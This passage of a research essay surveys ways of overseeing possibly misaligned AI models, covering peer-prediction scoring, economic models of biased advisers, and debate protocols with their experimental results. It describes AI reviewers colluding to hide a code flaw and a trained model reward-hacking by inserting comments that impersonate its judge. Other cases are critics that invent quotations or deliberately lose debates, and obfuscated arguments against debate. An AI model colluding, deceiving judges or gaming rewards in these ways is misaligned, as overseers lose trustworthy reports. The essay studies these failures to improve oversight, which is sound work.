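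The score is a weak signal on a single question. When a predictor with 0.36 billion parameters scored an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher on 79% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter predictor from the same family, it scored higher on only 44%. The scores' correlation with accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An overseer should therefore try several predictors on questions with known answers before relying on one, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

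### When false reports score well

An appendix to the same work varies the number of deceptive models among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Deceptive models among the four | Predictor with 7 billion parameters | Predictor with 0.36 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest models score higher | Honest models score higher |
| 2 | Deceptive models score higher | Honest models score higher |
| 3 | Deceptive models score higher | Mixed results |

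With the smaller predictor, a model that switched from deception to honesty while the others stayed the same raised its score on average, whether all or only some of the other three were deceptive. This is encouraging, but the models were not colluding in the sense used here. Each was told separately to give a convincing false answer, and they did not agree on which one. A shared false answer would be easier to predict from another model's report, so it should score better.

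Suppose four of the five reviewers have agreed to hide a flaw in the login system, and the predictor still predicts their reports as if they were sound reviewers. The fifth scores −0.62 in comparison with each of the others if it reports the flaw and 0.06 if it hides it, so the scoring penalizes the only honest report on that change.

Models could do even better by coordinating on something unrelated to the question. Suppose half of all changes are long, and all five reviewers call long changes "flawed" and short ones "clean". A predictor that has learned that the reviewers always agree, but not why, gives the target's report a probability of 0.5 without the source's report and 1 with it. Each report then earns log(1/0.5), or 0.69, about nine times what honest reviewers earn. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a model's report depends only on its own answer to the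 question.

Shared training could produce the same pattern without intent to deceive. If all the models have learned from similar code that long changes usually contain bugs, each may judge a change by its length. Kim and colleagues found that models often share wrong answers, which suggests that such habits are common. Training on peer prediction scores could strengthen a shared mistake, because the score rewards whatever makes the models' reports predictable from each other.

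Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the score might only measure similarity to an honest majority. When they repeated the test with models from three families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, weaker predictors still tended to detect deception better. So similarity to the majority doesn't explain all of their results. But these tests don't show what happens when the honest models share a false belief.

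When flaws are well hidden, the score can also discourage the reports that matter most. In the example, a reviewer scores better by reporting a flaw only if it estimates at least a 25% chance that another reviewer will flag the change too. If it finds a flaw that it expects the others to miss, it scores better by reporting "clean". Written explanations may reduce this problem. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a full explanation could help predict even a mistaken report. But the predictor would have to understand the explanation, and the smallest predictors may not.

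### Advisers with known biases

Peer prediction takes no account of why a model might lie. Economists have studied cases where a decision maker knows what each adviser wants but can't verify what it says. In those cases, a second adviser helps only if it wants something different from the first.

In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), two perfectly informed experts advise a decision maker who cares about the same outcome but would make a different choice than they would. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker never benefits from consulting both. For instance, two reviewers biased toward less testing than the overseer wants have the same reason to understate the risk, and neither has a reason to correct the other.

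Consulting both experts always helps if their biases are opposed. A reviewer that wants the change approved is credible when it reports a flaw, and one that wants it blocked is credible when it reports none. The decision maker still doesn't learn everything if each expert speaks only once. But the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), shows that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can lead opposed experts to reveal the whole truth.

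It is easier to get advisers to reveal everything they know when the decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that full revelation is then generally possible with more than one adviser, however strongly the advisers' interests conflict with the listener's.

Suppose the overseer has to decide how many hours to test a change and how many days to try it on a small group of users. Reviewer A wants two fewer hours of testing than the overseer does but agrees about the trial. Reviewer B wants the trial to be two days shorter but agrees about the testing. The overseer can ask A only about the trial and B only about the testing, and neither gains by lying. This fails if both reviewers want less testing than the overseer does, because then neither can be trusted about it.

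It also fails if the reviewers collude. Suppose each reviewer's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the outcome and the one it prefers. If both are honest, each one's dissatisfaction is 2², or 4. If A recommends one day too few as a favour to B, and B recommends one hour too few as a favour to A, each one's dissatisfaction falls to 1² + 1², or 2. Both reviewers are better off, but the overseer gets too few days and too few hours.

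An overseer who suspects misalignment usually doesn't know the models' goals, so these results are hard to apply directly. But the overseer can assign the models opposing tasks and reward each for succeeding at its own.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such a contest in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making arguments. A human judge decides which model wins. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

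Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to understand. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that closely resembles the code review. One model writes a change, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check a version number and doesn't need to read the rest of the program.

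Debate works only if the honest model can find the wrong step. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that neither side can locate the error. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. No known method can do that in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

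### Winning without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem with prover-estimator debate. The prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, now states how likely they are to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one. The prover gains more when the estimator's error is larger, and it loses if it gets the direction wrong.

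Suppose the prover splits a false claim into five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each an 80% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 80% is too low, it gains 0.2 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.8 when it is false:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The prover can't expect to profit from any of the subclaims, so the estimator can reject the overall claim without finding the flaw.

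Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match a dishonest prover while using computing effort comparable to the prover's. The effort stays comparable only if the number of subclaims at each step, q, is small. The limit on the estimator's effort contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

They also prove that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. A code writer can make its argument more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. The protocol rejects a true claim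 if the only arguments for it are unstable, which is inconvenient but safe.

The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096, which seems a weak training signal. A July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability.

Collusion would defeat this protocol too. The estimator could report that the false subclaims are certainly true, and the prover could accept those probabilities and steer the debate to a true subclaim, so the person judging the last step would see nothing wrong.

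### Whether debate helps the judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and a judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition, one model argued for a single answer, which was right half the time, and the judge could ask the model questions.

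| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but they began below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with that many, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Voting did better, and giving more weight to confident judges raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

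The title's claim about AI models is a little too strong. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o when the researchers gave them true or false initial beliefs. But an overseer can't assume that an AI judge will benefit. When AI judges discussed a debate as a panel, discussion favoured the truth in panels of different models but not in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time in the mixed panels, compared with 16.5% and 8.6% in the panels of copies.

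*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, where the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

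Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. The overseer could therefore ask one of the code reviewers to argue against each change, and have a capable judge run the examples that reviewer provides. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

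### Training models to debate

Debate may be more valuable in training, where a model has thousands of attempts to learn how to fool its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, where the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments.

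In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy didn't collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training with the correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more because an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

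The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit their length. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and bluffed about errors. Letting the first model rebut the critic helped in this case, although rebuttals did not help in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

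### Debaters that would rather lose

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that debaters have an incentive to collaborate if their rewards are not zero-sum, possibly at the expense of accuracy. With zero-sum rewards, two debaters can't both gain from a deal if they care only about winning. But a critic that values winning at 1 and getting a flaw in the program past review at 5 will lose the debate on purpose. Two copies of a misaligned model could both want this outcome and work toward it without exchanging messages.

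Training counteracts this to some extent, because it weakens any behaviour that loses debates, regardless of the model's goals. Kenton and colleagues came close to testing collusion when they instructed one player to give wrong answers and the other to persuade the judge to accept them. Accuracy started much lower than without these instructions but recovered to about the same peak. They call such instructions a fairly mild test and leave learned misalignment to future work. A critic that deliberately lost only one debate in 1,000 would give up at most 0.1% of its reward, so training would do little to stop it.

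Making debaters compete also has drawbacks. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that competition can be worse for learning than cooperation, and that small errors by the judge can do disproportionate damage. An overseer who trusted the debaters might therefore prefer cooperation. If the debaters may be misaligned, the overseer has to accept these drawbacks, because a misaligned critic may have no reason to expose the other model unless it is rewarded for winning.
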